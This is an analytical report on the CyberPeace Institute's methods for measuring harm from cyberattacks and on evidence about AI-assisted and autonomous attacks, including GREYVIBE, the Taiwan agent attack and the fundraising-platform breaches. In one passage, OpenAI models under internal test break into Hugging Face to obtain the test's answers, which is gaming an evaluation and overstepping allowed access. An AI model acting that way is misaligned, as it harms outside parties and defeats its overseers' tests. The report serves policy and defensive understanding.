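# The CyberPeace Institute on AI-enabled cyber threats to peace and security

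## The Institute and how it measures harm from cyberattacks

The CyberPeace Institute is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva that gives nonprofits free cybersecurity help and documents what cyberattacks do to people. It renamed itself Protect.ngo in 2026. Its chief executive, Stéphane Duguin, has warned the UN Security Council that artificial intelligence already speeds up cyberattacks and could one day run one without human direction. Such warnings are credible partly because the Institute keeps records of attacks.

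The idea for the Institute came from Microsoft. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack hit more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, including systems behind Britain's National Health Service, and six weeks later the NotPetya attack disabled computers across Ukraine. According to Microsoft's *The CyberPeace Institute is helping NGOs defend themselves* (2025), the company's security leaders then imagined an independent body that would pool several companies' data on attackers. Microsoft designed and funded the Institute with Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy, and it opened in 2019. Duguin, who came from the EU police agency Europol, told Seifert (2025), of the consultancy Brunswick, that the Ford Foundation also gave seed money. By the time of that interview, the Institute had about 30 employees and a second office in The Hague, which opened in October 2024, according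 to Security Delta, a Dutch security network. The Institute is separate from the Indian CyberPeace Foundation, whose founder Vineet Kumar presented a "Cyber Peace Index" in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global CyberPeace index* (2025).

The CyberPeace Institute changed its name to Protect.ngo between 19 February 2026, when a Security Delta headline still used the old name, and June 2026, when *Celebrating 12 years of Project Galileo*, by Woolbright, Funk and Bennett, referred to it as "Protect.ngo (formerly CyberPeace Institute)". Duguin told Xarxanet, a website for nonprofits, in a 2026 interview that the new name reflects an operational focus: "'Protect' is our concrete mandate."

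The Institute claims to be independent and neutral, and its statement of principles commits it to the stability of cyberspace, "not the interests of any individual actors". But its money and manpower come from interested parties. Digital Watch's *CyberPeace Institute* lists Microsoft, Mastercard and the security firms Okta and Rapid7 among the Institute's corporate partners. Since late 2025 the Institute has also had a grant from the Common Good Cyber Fund, whose partners include Britain, Canada and Australia, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *When Cyberattacks Target the Helpers*. None of this shows that a funder has influenced a finding. But security companies gain when the threat looks large, and Microsoft, as a major AI developer, has an interest in what the Institute says to AI developers.

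Duguin describes the Institute's mission as twofold: to defend nonprofits and to expose harm. It defends nonprofits through a volunteer programme, CyberPeace Builders (now Cyber Builders), which began in 2021. A nonprofit answers 30 questions about its security, in less than 20 minutes, and receives a score and five recommended "missions". A vetted professional from a partner company can carry out each one. By mid-2026 the programme had mobilised over 1,800 volunteers for more than 700 nonprofits. Duguin puts the commercial value of the help in 2025 at $9.5 million. That figure needs some caution, because it would come to almost $3,900 an hour at the 2024 volume, when, according to Digital Watch, volunteers logged 2,442 hours on just over 1,000 missions. Either the hours rose severalfold in 2025 or the sum includes more than volunteers' time.

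### From attack to harm

The Institute defines a cyberattack broadly, as any attack through a computer network or system that aims to disrupt, destroy, control or spy on computers and data, or to influence what its targets perceive or do. Disinformation can therefore count as a cyberattack.

Two kinds of attack recur in the Institute's records, phishing and ransomware. In phishing, an attacker poses as a trusted sender to obtain passwords or other private information. One such attack cost an American hunger relief organisation over $923,000 in 2020. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them, or for not publishing them. In 2024 attackers demanded $300,000 from a clean-water charity, and people waited longer for sanitation as a result.

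The *Report of Expert Meeting on the development of a Harms Methodology* (2023), the CyberPeace Institute's fullest account of harm, defines it as a negative impact on victims' physical, psychological, social or economic well-being, on their physical or economic security, or on the environment. The usual measures of a cyberattack are the time needed to restore systems, the financial cost and the number of records stolen, all of which describe what happened to the organisation under attack. In its proposal for the Internet Governance Forum's *Addressing the gap in measuring the harm of cyberattacks* (2022), the Institute argued that these measures leave out what the attack did to people.

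The 2023 draft sets out a way to fill the gap. An analyst starts from the digital event, such as a wiped server, and follows its effects outward, first to services, institutions and finances, then to people, society and the environment. The analyst then considers the context, using a "theory of violence" that the Institute borrows from public health. In this theory, the impact of a violent act depends on the perpetrator's intent and capacity and on the victim's vulnerability. If any of these is absent, there is no impact, so each is also a place to intervene.

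The Institute records the intent behind an attack but does not use it to measure harm. Experts who reviewed the method in November 2023 pointed out that a person can suffer the same injury from an accident, negligence, a deliberate attack or "rogue AI". The Institute accepted the point, and its definition of "cyber violence" now includes negligent use and "autonomous action" of digital technologies, with a footnote giving artificial intelligence as an example. Harm from an autonomous cyberattack would therefore count in full, whether or not anyone had intended it.

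The analyst then sorts the effects into five categories (physical, psychological, social, deprivational and environmental), picks indicators for each and gathers the data. For the last step, scoring, the draft favours a scorecard that rates each kind of human harm separately, some in units such as deaths or dollars and others on a scale such as "negligible to severe". The scorecard has no overall total because nobody has a defensible way to weigh, say, trauma against lost income.

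### A worked example

One of the draft's two test cases is Vastaamo, a Finnish company with 28 psychotherapy centres. Attackers entered its systems in November 2018 and again in March 2019, and took about 36,000 patients' records, including therapy notes. In September 2020 they demanded 40 bitcoin, then about €450,000. After Vastaamo refused, the attackers began posting 100 records a day online and told patients to pay €500 each to have their own removed.

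The draft groups its findings under headings such as "operational" and "human" impact. Sorted into the five categories, they look like this:

| Category | What it covers | Vastaamo |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Death, injury, damage to physical or digital objects | No deaths or injuries listed |
| Psychological | Severe mental suffering "tantamount to injury" | About 30,000 people received ransom demands; over 25,000 went to the police; distressed callers overwhelmed support charities |
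| Social | Damage to autonomy, development and access to information; lost trust | Setback to Finnish efforts against the stigma of mental illness |
| Deprivational | Lost services, income, work or reputation | Bankruptcy and the end of services at 28 centres; around 100 cases of further victimisation by February 2022 |
| Environmental | Widespread, long-term and severe damage to nature | None; the draft has no indicators yet |

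A count of incidents would record one attack here, or two if each intrusion is counted separately. A financial measure would start from the €450,000 ransom, which the company never paid. The demands on patients, at €500 for each of 30,000 people, could have earned at most €15 million, but that figure is a poor measure of how the extortion affected them. The harm card focuses on the patients. There were about seven police complaints for every ten stolen records.

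The other test case was an attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. It knocked 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline and cut remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines, which took about nine weeks to restore. Tens of thousands of Ukrainians could not get reliable information from their government. The Viasat attack was much larger in machines affected and downtime, but the Vastaamo attack probably did more psychological damage. The method does not provide a way to determine which was worse overall, which a minister dividing a single budget may want to know.

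The definitions of harm are inconsistent, because the general definition counts any negative impact on psychological well-being, while the psychological category begins only at severe suffering. A police complaint shows that someone felt wronged or afraid, but it is not a diagnosis. The experts suggested borrowing measures from psychiatry and insurance, but doubted that such data would be easy to collect. They also asked where to stop counting indirect effects. One suggestion was to follow the Mercalli scale, which grades an earthquake by its observed effects, and to describe indirect harm without trying to total it.

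The aim has support outside the Institute. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) lists similar obstacles, including failures nobody notices and victims who never report, but still calls harm the most direct measure of progress in cybersecurity. The method, however, has developed slowly. The Institute began work on it in 2022 and planned to finish in 2024. In September 2024 it was still seeking guidance on key questions, according to its *Second Expert Meeting on the development of a Harms Methodology* (2024). No finished version seems to have appeared since, although Duguin spoke in 2026 of lessons learned "through our Harm Methodology".

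### What the published figures count

The Institute's best-known numbers come from counting attacks, not from harm cards. In his 2024 speech to the Security Council, Duguin reported 3,225 cyberattack campaigns linked to the war in Ukraine, by 127 threat actors, against 24 sectors of critical infrastructure in 56 countries. Close to 70% of the attacks hit organisations outside the countries at war. This strongly suggests that the cyber conflict spread well beyond Ukraine and Russia, but the counts are weak evidence of how much anyone suffered, because an hour-long website outage can count as much as the attack on Viasat.

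The sources also limit the datasets. The Institute told a UN working group in 2024 that its researchers build them by monitoring open sources, which favours attacks that victims disclose or attackers boast about. For the 127 actors, the 2023 draft states that the Institute documents attributions made by others and makes none itself, though elsewhere it mentions long experience of research to identify those responsible.

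The healthcare figures come closer to measuring harm. Over two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, the Institute recorded 500 attacks on healthcare in 43 countries, a count Duguin called "not even the tip of the iceberg". The attackers stole the data of more than 20 million patients and caused over five years of cumulative disruption. The attacks averaged at least 40,000 patients' data stolen and nearly four days of disruption each. Duguin spoke of redirected ambulances and cancelled appointments, but the totals do not show how many patients fared worse because of the attacks.

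The CyberPeace Tracer, a public platform on threats to civil society, logged over 600,000 "digital threats" between 2018 and about December 2025, according to the International Civil Society Centre. This is the largest figure here and needs the most careful reading, because about 99% of the total is phishing emails and exposed credentials. There were nearly 380,000 phishing emails and 216,000 exposed credentials, or leaked login details.

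The CyberPeaceTracer measures nonprofits' exposure to cyberattacks far more than the damage attacks cause. Woolbright explains in *Helping civil society monitor cyber attacks with the CyberPeaceTracer* that the Institute connects nonprofits to an email filter run by the internet company Cloudflare and collects data on the threats it flags. An email that the filter blocks is a failed attempt. A leaked password could give an attacker access, but the count does not show whether anyone used it.

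The total is also a poor guide to trends. Posts by the Institute put it at 441,000 in June 2025, including 254,000 phishing emails and 184,000 credentials. Roughly four fifths of the growth over the next six months came from phishing, which could reflect more phishing or more nonprofits behind the filter. The labels also change, with the running total called "threats" in June and "incidents" in July and September. The over 205,000 "data leaks and breaches" reported in August are almost certainly the same items as the credentials, because the figure falls neatly between the June and December credential counts. Microsoft's article, also from August, gives 155,993 "cyberattacks" on nonprofits in four years.

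Woolbright and colleagues found that civil society groups faced attempts to exploit website vulnerabilities at more than seven times the rate of Cloudflare's other customers. This comparison, which the Tracer does not make, is better evidence that nonprofits are unusually exposed.

### Whether the data record AI

None of the datasets appears to record whether an attacker used AI. The Institute's list of incident types, on the page presenting its civil society, healthcare and Ukraine platforms, has eleven kinds of cyberattack, from malware to attacks on connected devices, and five kinds of harmful content. Only "AI generated harmful content" mentions AI, and it covers text, images and video that mislead or defraud. A phishing email written by a language model would most naturally be classed as phishing, the same as one written by a person. The Ukraine platform's *Impact & Harm* page graphs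 the who, what and when of attacks but has nothing on AI. The Institute itself uses AI heavily to extract names from reports and remove duplicates.

These figures therefore cannot show what share of attacks involves AI, whether that share is growing, or whether such attacks do more harm than others. A field for AI use would be easy to add to the database, but it would be hard to fill in because the recipient of a fluent fraudulent email can rarely tell whether AI wrote it.

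The records provide a baseline for the harm cyberattacks can do without generative AI. The Vastaamo and Viasat attacks and most of the pandemic attacks on hospitals came before generative AI was in wide use, and they did serious harm without it. Evidence that AI has changed the attacks themselves has to come from the companies that build the models, the firms that investigate intrusions, and tests of what the models can do.

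## From AI-assisted to autonomous cyberattacks

The Institute's main argument about AI and cyberattacks takes up one paragraph of the speech that Duguin gave to the UN Security Council on 20 June 2024. Most of the speech was about other things, such as the war in Ukraine and North Korean theft. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), Duguin made four claims about AI:

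1. Attackers already use AI to scale up steps they were taking anyway.
2. Some groups are experimenting with generative AI to automate parts of an attack.
3. If these tests succeed, a malicious actor "could willingly or accidentally trigger an autonomous cyberattack".
4. That risk is "unacceptable".

The steps in the first claim are part of what security specialists call the cyber kill chain, the sequence an attacker follows from choosing a target to achieving the aim. Duguin said, for example, that AI saves time in picking targets, automates the search for vulnerabilities (software flaws that can let an attacker in) and helps attackers produce more phishing messages.

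The first two claims describe the world of 2024 and the third is a forecast. The fourth is a judgement, and it gave the passage its heading in the CyberPeace Institute's text of the speech, "The Unacceptable Risk of Autonomous Cyberattacks". Duguin did not say how likely an autonomous attack was, or why it would be worse than an ordinary one. The best reason to treat autonomous attacks as a separate risk is probably that an AI system can try something else when defenders block it. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine with nobody directing it, repeats a fixed routine, so defenders can stop it by blocking that routine. Loss of control cannot be the whole reason, because WannaCry, which Duguin mentioned in the same speech, was a worm that spread long before generative AI.

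### Three degrees of automation

Whether the forecast has come true depends partly on what counts as autonomous. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a July paper to which Duguin contributed a statement, distinguishes three degrees of autonomy. In an AI-assisted attack, a person directs every step and AI helps with some of them. In a partly automated attack, a person sets the goal and checks in, while an AI system chains tasks and operates the tools. In a fully autonomous attack, the system carries out the whole attack without meaningful human involvement.

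These definitions don't cover someone who chooses a target, starts the system and then leaves it to run. That person has some involvement but doesn't check in. Duguin's word "trigger" suggests that he had this case in mind.

### AI-assisted attacks

The first claim has held up well. GREYVIBE, a Russian-speaking group that has attacked Ukrainian soldiers, officials and businesses since at least August 2025, is a clear example. In *GREYVIBE*, a study for the Finnish security firm WithSecure, Hassan Nejad found strong signs that the group used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the image generator Ideogram throughout its operations. The group used AI to make pictures for fake Ukrainian adult-club websites that delivered spyware, to help write its malware and to produce commands for use after a break-in. One of its fake sites posed as a Latvian platform for development organisations. People appear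 to have remained in charge, because activity on victims' machines followed Moscow working hours, which an unattended AI system would not need to keep.

Even with AI, GREYVIBE is not very skilled. Hassan Nejad rates the group as low to moderately sophisticated, and flaws in one of its programs, which it probably wrote with AI, let WithSecure watch its activity for months. In a press statement, WithSecure (2026) argues that AI now lets groups build custom malware and sustain campaigns that they once could not have. This is plausible, but nobody knows what GREYVIBE could have done without AI.

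AI may help attackers more by finding vulnerabilities than by writing fluent phishing messages. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 33% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2024, and by phishing in 14%, according to the technology news site TechInformed. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Criminals planned to use this exploit on a large scale to bypass two-factor login checks in a popular administration tool, though they would still have needed valid passwords. Google warned the maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own errors probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google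 says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The published evidence is stronger for the exploit, whose code had tutorial-style comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of a language model. The evidence that AI found the flaw is that it was a logic error, which language models are better at spotting than older scanning tools. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. But AI could also have found it, since AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws in an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency. In either case, people planned the campaign, so it was AI-assisted rather than autonomous.

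### Partly automated attacks and the Taiwan case

Duguin did not name any of the groups that were experimenting with automation in 2024, but by 2026 there were documented examples. The Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed a suspected Chinese group that had used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. The agents kept a running record of findings about the target, chose which tool to use next and checked possible vulnerabilities, apparently with little supervision. Google describes reconnaissance and testing, not a completed break-in. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, automates a later stage of an attack. It sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, and the model's reply determines where the program taps or swipes.

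The case closest to Duguin's forecast became public in August 2026, when the Israeli security firm Dream reported that a team of AI agents had spent four days attacking an Asian government. A person with knowledge of the attack identified the government to the *Financial Times* as Taiwan's. ICTjournal's *Des agents IA auraient mené une cyberattaque autonome contre Taïwan* (2026) reports that up to eight agents worked at once. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, and the operation then spread to the nuclear safety authority and at least seven energy companies. Unlike a worm, the system kept re-ranking its possible routes, and when one failed it could send another agent to research a new approach.

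Accounts differ on how autonomous the attack was. Dream's strategy chief, Amir Becker, said he had never seen an attack on a government that was autonomous from end to end. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent, reports that experts believe it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. But Taiwan's digital ministry said the hackers combined manual operations with AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). In the same story, Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep objected that "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the target and set the objective.

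Thomas's objection is mostly about what "autonomous" means. Hardly any deliberate attack will ever qualify if the term requires that no human chose the target. Dream's account does fit a definition in which the AI system chose and carried out the steps after a person launched the attack. The ministry's mention of manual operations is a more serious objection because it concerns those steps. AsiaOne's account does not specify which steps people carried out, and Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. Dream and the ministry may not even have been describing the same attack, though both date it to July and mention the agent software OpenClaw. On this evidence, the attack was highly automated and possibly autonomous in Duguin's sense.

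The cautious view had been stronger six months earlier, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". The report, as quoted by TechInformed, explained that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. Researchers had seen agents issue irrelevant commands, lose track of where they were and fail to recover from simple errors.

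That reason has weakened quickly. According to the Paris Peace Forum, Anthropic's model Mythos completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, in a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026. A 30% success rate is quite useful to an attacker who can try again. The simulated network had no live defenders, so the result applies only to weakly defended systems, which many nonprofits run. The Forum found in July that full autonomy was still uncommon in real attacks, and one disputed case in Taiwan does not overturn that finding.

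### Attacks by accident

Duguin's phrase "willingly or accidentally" covers two forecasts, and an incident in July 2026 is relevant to the accidental one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, had broken into Hugging Face, an outside platform for AI developers, to get the test's answers.

OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone chose Hugging Face as a target, so this was an accidental autonomous cyberattack. Unlike in Duguin's scenario, the people who started it were a developer's staff, not malicious actors. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off safeguards it uses in released products, and one of the models was a research prototype. These unusual conditions make the incident less worrying for ordinary users of AI, but they matter less for Duguin's argument, because a malicious actor would also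 want a model that does not refuse and would probably take less care to contain it.

The incident is therefore strong evidence that an accidental attack is possible. There seems to be no public case of a criminal or state group losing control of an AI system in this way. The incident also suggests that Duguin framed the risk too narrowly, since a company that doesn't intend to attack anyone can also cause such an attack.

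The word "unacceptable" is harder to test. The Institute's own standard is harm to people, and the degree of automation is a poor guide to that. The agents in Dream's account took far fewer records than the Vastaamo attackers, who did not use generative AI. Duguin's judgement also depends on autonomous attacks being more numerous, harder to stop or more harmful than others. The agents' ability to change tactics makes this plausible, but the cases so far do not establish it.

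### Does AI make attribution harder?

Duguin also told the Council that several changes in the threat were together hampering attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. More groups were taking part in conflicts, attackers were combining hacking with disinformation, states were using cyberattacks to evade sanctions, and AI was coming.

There is good reason to think AI could make attacks harder to attribute. Investigators link attacks through recurring traces, such as reused code, and a group that has AI rewrite its tools every few weeks leaves fewer of them. Hassan Nejad writes that this "may" complicate attribution, though in WithSecure's press statement he says more firmly that GREYVIBE's new profile "complicates tracking and attribution".

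The GREYVIBE investigation gives the theory mixed support. WithSecure could not link the group to any known one, as the theory predicts. But it found Russian comments in the code and computers set to Moscow time, and the badly made malware let it watch the operators at work. Its main remaining doubt is whether the group belongs to the Russian state, works under its direction or is a mixed team of officials and criminals. That doubt comes from the group's ties to cybercrime and has little to do with AI, so it mainly supports Duguin's point about the growing variety of attackers.

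AI agents can also leave more evidence than people do. Dream reconstructed the attack on the Asian government from an online archive of 1,395 files, which included internal communications in simplified Chinese. Its researchers consider a link to China highly likely but do not name a group. They could not determine which AI model the agents ran on.

The OpenAI incident also shows that it can be hard to tell who is behind an AI agent. Hugging Face detected an agent and had begun to contain it before learning whose it was, and OpenAI then identified the models as its own. A malicious operator would not come forward. If the operator used a commercial model, its developer might still find the activity in its logs. There may be no such logs for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, and the Paris Peace Forum reports that malicious activity is moving towards these models.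 Even if a government correctly identified the operator, it might not know whether the operator intended the attack, and it would want to know that before retaliating.

AI probably makes attribution harder in some cases, but nobody appears to have compared how often investigators identify attackers who use AI with how often they identify those who don't. In the Forum's paper, Duguin describes attacks as becoming "more scalable, automated, and deniable". There is good evidence that they are becoming more scalable and automated, but much less that they are becoming more deniable.

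### The claim about minutes

In 2024 Duguin warned of what could happen. In the 2026 interview with Xarxanet he said that frontier models, the most capable ones, can already find vulnerabilities on their own and "execute complex cyberattacks in just a few minutes", too fast for people to respond. He said that *Racing the Cyber Clock*, an open letter he had signed with other nonprofit leaders, describes this situation.

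The letter is more careful about speed and autonomy. The version published by the International Civil Society Centre, *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders*, states that models such as Mythos can identify vulnerabilities and "accelerate cyber operations at unprecedented speed and scale". It gives no number of minutes and does not describe the models as acting autonomously. The signatories wrote that these capabilities were not yet widely available, so they believe defenders have a few months to prepare.

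The Mythos test and the OpenAI incident now give fair support to the claim about autonomy, but there is much less support for the claim that complex attacks can take only minutes. The agents in Dream's account worked for four days. The Paris Peace Forum cites a median of 72 minutes between entry and the theft of data in the fastest intrusions, from a review of more than 750 serious incidents. That is about four times faster than a year earlier, but it excludes the time attackers took to get in and is not limited to attacks that used AI. A model may well find a single flaw in minutes, but none of these sources documents a complex attack completed from start to finish that quickly.

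Duguin could make the same argument without specifying minutes, because an attack only has to move faster than its victim can respond, and a charity with no technical staff may need days to notice a break-in. An article by the International Civil Society Centre, which published the letter with the Institute, mentions the OpenAI incident and makes the more defensible claim that AI can now discover vulnerabilities faster than most organisations can fix them. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation has shrunk from weeks to days or hours.

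The claim about minutes may also come true soon. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months. Three months earlier, its estimate had been closer to eight months. The models it tested that spring exceeded even the faster trend.

### How good is the evidence of misuse?

Most of what the public knows about AI in real attacks comes from companies that sell security or AI. The Paris Peace Forum's paper explains why these companies each see only part of an attack. An AI developer can see what users ask its model to do, but rarely learns whether a break-in followed. A firm that monitors networks sees the suspicious traffic but not the requests to the model. Security software on the victim's computer records what the attacker did there, but usually cannot show whether AI was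 involved. These three kinds of record are hard to combine because there is no agreed standard for marking an incident as AI-related.

If defenders often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, some of the paper's own numbers are less reliable. The paper reports that operations by attackers using AI rose by about 89% in 2025, a figure from the security firm CrowdStrike, which tracks more than 250 groups. Part of that rise could come from better detection or a broader definition of AI use. TechInformed cites Verizon's 2025 data breach report for a doubling of AI-written text in malicious emails over two years, and that figure has the same problem. Both trends are probably real, but neither figure is a good measure of how much AI has added to the damage.

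The Forum considers it safe to assume that attackers use AI, and it does not conclude that the threat is small. It argues that governments should ask how much capability AI adds and what effects it has. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, similarly says in the paper that AI is often one factor in a larger criminal scheme, and that the difficulty is working out how it changed the crime.

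Duguin accepts that the evidence is thin. In his statement for the paper, he warns that without transparency about how attackers use AI, governments risk "building policies on incomplete evidence" and leaving out the most vulnerable. The Forum planned to publish a yearly index of AI-enabled threats, starting in November 2026. Its list of useful data includes the effects of attacks on nonprofits, hospitals and local governments.

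## Information manipulation and the AI tools nonprofits use

The Institute argues that cyberattacks and information manipulation are converging. Information manipulation is a deceptive effort to shape what people believe, for example by impersonating a charity online or circulating a deepfake, a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of a real person. Duguin told Xarxanet that attackers run manipulation campaigns on a "shared technical backbone" and reinforce them with ordinary intrusions.

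He was partly restating an older position. On a page about the link between disinformation and cyberattacks, the CyberPeace Institute gives examples of each helping the other, none of which depends on generative AI. The spread of false information about COVID-19 led to a rise in cyberattacks. In 2020, a "hack and leak" operation against the European Medicines Agency used stolen documents in a campaign to influence opinion. Some groups also use the same tools, people and infrastructure for both purposes. The Institute cites Islamic State, which used its technical skills for propaganda and hacking.

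### Shared infrastructure

The best public evidence that disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks share infrastructure concerns Doppelganger, a Russian disinformation campaign known for copying the websites of real newspapers. *How Russia uses EU companies for propaganda*, a 2024 investigation by Qurium, a nonprofit that protects independent media online, traced the companies hosting the campaign. Qurium concluded that the actors providing disinformation services also offered phishing, data theft and scams. *Hacks and Propaganda*, by the German investigative journalists at Correctiv, traced servers used by both a Russian disinformation campaign and pro-Russian hackers to two Moldovan brothers. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned the brothers and their company, Stark Industries Solutions, for enabling both kinds of activity, according to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead*.

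This is strong evidence that hackers and propagandists share suppliers, at least in Russian operations, but weaker evidence that the same people do both. A hosting company rents servers to many customers who may not know one another, and Recorded Future, a threat intelligence firm, connects Stark to state operations from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China as well as to criminals. Qurium's conclusion supports the Institute more directly because it concerns actors who sell both services. But a single investigation cannot show that attackers combine the two more often than they used to.

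### The Democracy Resilience reports and H-ARMOR

When Duguin spoke of convergence, he cited the reports of the European Democracy Resilience Network. The Institute ran this pilot project from August 2025 to January 2026 with Qurium and EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels. More than 30 civil society organisations took part. The network extended the Institute's volunteer programme beyond cybersecurity to disinformation, impersonation and doxing (publishing people's private information to intimidate them).

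The partners held a workshop on 15 September 2025 and worked with the organisations to design a dashboard that would help them detect and understand combined attacks. They also invited groups that had suffered an "information integrity attack" to complete a short survey, according to EU DisinfoLab. One of the two reports summarises the workshop, and the other sets out the blueprint for the network. EU DisinfoLab's summaries of the reports describe the dashboard concept but contain no cases or counts of attacks. The partners still needed money to turn the concept into a working product.

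A consultation of this kind is a sensible way to design a service, since participants can explain what help they need. It is a poor basis for a claim about trends, though, because it draws organisations that already feel threatened and so cannot show how common the threat is. The partners also deliberately left "analysis, or attribution" out of the network's work so that members would cooperate instead of competing. It is hard to show that two campaigns share a backbone without analysing who uses which servers. Qurium did this analysis in 2024, and its investigation supports Duguin's claim better than the reports he cited.

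The Institute's H-ARMOR project may eventually supply more evidence. Duguin told Xarxanet that it aims to connect technical investigations of cyberattacks with work on information manipulation, and to provide the evidence needed to "actively disrupt hostile ecosystems". The Institute does not seem to have published a method, case or finding from the project. Disrupting a hostile group also goes well beyond the network's defensive role, because it requires first establishing which servers and accounts belong to the group.

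Very little of this material is about AI. EU DisinfoLab's description of the network does not mention it. Duguin's example of impersonation is a fraudulent 2023 social media campaign that used a Spanish humanitarian organisation's name to collect people's personal and banking details. He also described attackers who copy a nonprofit's branding onto cloned websites to cheat donors or spread disinformation. AI can make such copies faster to produce and more convincing, but people have also made them without it, and Duguin did not say that AI played a part in the Spanish case. The Internet Society Foundation, one of the Institute's funders, lists deepfakes among the threats to civil society, but this does not show how often they occur.

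GREYVIBE's fake websites, which combined AI-made pictures with hidden spyware, are better evidence that AI can be used for manipulation and cyberattacks at the same time. However, the sites deceived people in order to hack them, not to change their political opinions. The Institute has good grounds for saying that manipulation and cyberattacks overlap, but it has published much less evidence that AI is bringing them together.

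### The attacks on fundraising platforms

In the autumn of 2026, attackers broke into several platforms that nonprofits use to collect donations and keep donor records. DonorPerfect took its software offline on 10 November, which cut off 11,000 customers just before the busiest giving season (Lake, *Nonprofit fundraising platforms like GoFundMe Pro, DonorPerfect are under attack*, 2026). Nonprofits received 37% of their 2025 online revenue in December. Most customers regained access to the core system by 19 November, but the attack had delayed appeals and donations (DysruptionHub, *DonorPerfect cyberattack delays year-end fundraising*, 2026).

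The claim that the attackers used AI comes mainly from Lauren Sheehan, president of SofterWare, which owns DonorPerfect. Sheehan said in The NonProfit Times' *Multiple Fundraising Platforms Targeted By Bots* (2026) that the company had "a lot of evidence" that the attackers were "utilizing AI bots".

The phrase "AI bot" could mean several things. A bot is any program that acts online automatically, and attackers have used simple ones to probe websites for decades. An "AI bot" might be an agent that chooses its own next step, which would make the attack at least partly automated, or an ordinary bot whose code a language model wrote, which would make the attack AI-assisted.

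The details that Sheehan and other sources gave do not establish whether the attackers' tools used AI. The attackers first got in through DonorPerfect's marketing website. The bots' internet addresses were all outside the United States, although the attackers could have rerouted their traffic to hide their location. Another technology executive had emailed SofterWare about an attack by "the same bad actor". These details suggest a coordinated campaign with automated tools, but they would look much the same if the tools contained no AI. Better evidence would be a record of an agent's decisions, like the archive of files that Dream found in the Taiwan case, or logs from the provider of any model the attackers used. SofterWare may have such evidence but does not appear to have published any. Sheehan was also speaking two days after the shutdown, while the investigation was still under way, and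 a company that has just suffered a break-in has some interest in describing the attacker as advanced.

Other victims' statements did not mention AI. GoFundMe confirmed that someone had accessed GoFundMe Pro, its platform for nonprofits, and obtained donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. The attacker also took some organisations' login details for a connected donor database. In its statement to Lake, the company blamed "bad actors" who were probably trying other fundraising platforms too. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lost donors' contact details and giving history in a breach that began on 28 October at its supplier Soapbox Engage, according to Greig (2026) in *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says third-party breach leaked donation info*. Its spokesperson referred only to "unauthorized users". Proof that AI agents attacked DonorPerfect would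 not show that they attacked the others.

The NonProfit Times, a trade newspaper, nevertheless stated as fact in its first report that AI bots had attacked multiple platforms. The same article mentioned an outage at Microsoft. The US homeland security secretary later said with "98% certainty" that the outages at large companies that month were not cyberattacks. The newspaper's *Fundraising Platform Tech Issues Seem To Be Spreading* (2026) then grouped platforms it described as under attack by AI bots with platforms whose owners had shut them down as a precaution. By December the newspaper was advertising an online session titled *When AI Bots Attack Your Nonprofit* (2026).

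AI may well have been involved, since agents could do such work by late 2026. But the public evidence for this is largely one executive's word, so a careful database of incidents would record AI's role as alleged. The harm is much better documented than the method. The stolen data also gives some support to the Institute's argument about convergence, because a fraudster who knows what a donor gave last year can write a more convincing false appeal.

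### Why AI tools expose nonprofits

The attackers reached Carnegie and GoFundMe's customers through software these nonprofits had obtained from someone else. Nonprofits also depend on outside suppliers for AI. *Breaking the machine*, a January 2026 article by Leimgruber and Lazar for the UN's crime research institute, describes organisations that use AI to allocate aid, manage data about the people they serve and coordinate emergency response. Outside companies build many of these systems and host them in the cloud. Leimgruber heads the Institute's support for nonprofits, and Lazar works on it.

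They give three reasons why attackers choose nonprofits:

- **What they do.** Nonprofits fill gaps in social services and press visibly for change, so some actors want to discredit or disable them.
- **What they know.** They hold sensitive data about vulnerable people, local networks and their own plans, which attackers can steal or use for extortion.
- **What they have.** They raise money, and donors restrict most of it to projects, so very little goes to security.

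These reasons explain attacks on nonprofits in general and would hold even if no nonprofit used AI. The article also makes two points that bear more directly on AI. Nonprofits often rely on donated or discounted tools that they cannot fully configure or monitor, and the urgency of their work leads them to adopt new technology before anyone has checked it properly. Leimgruber and Lazar also cite more than 590,000 threats to the sector since 2018, but that figure is the Tracer's running total and not evidence of attacks on AI tools.

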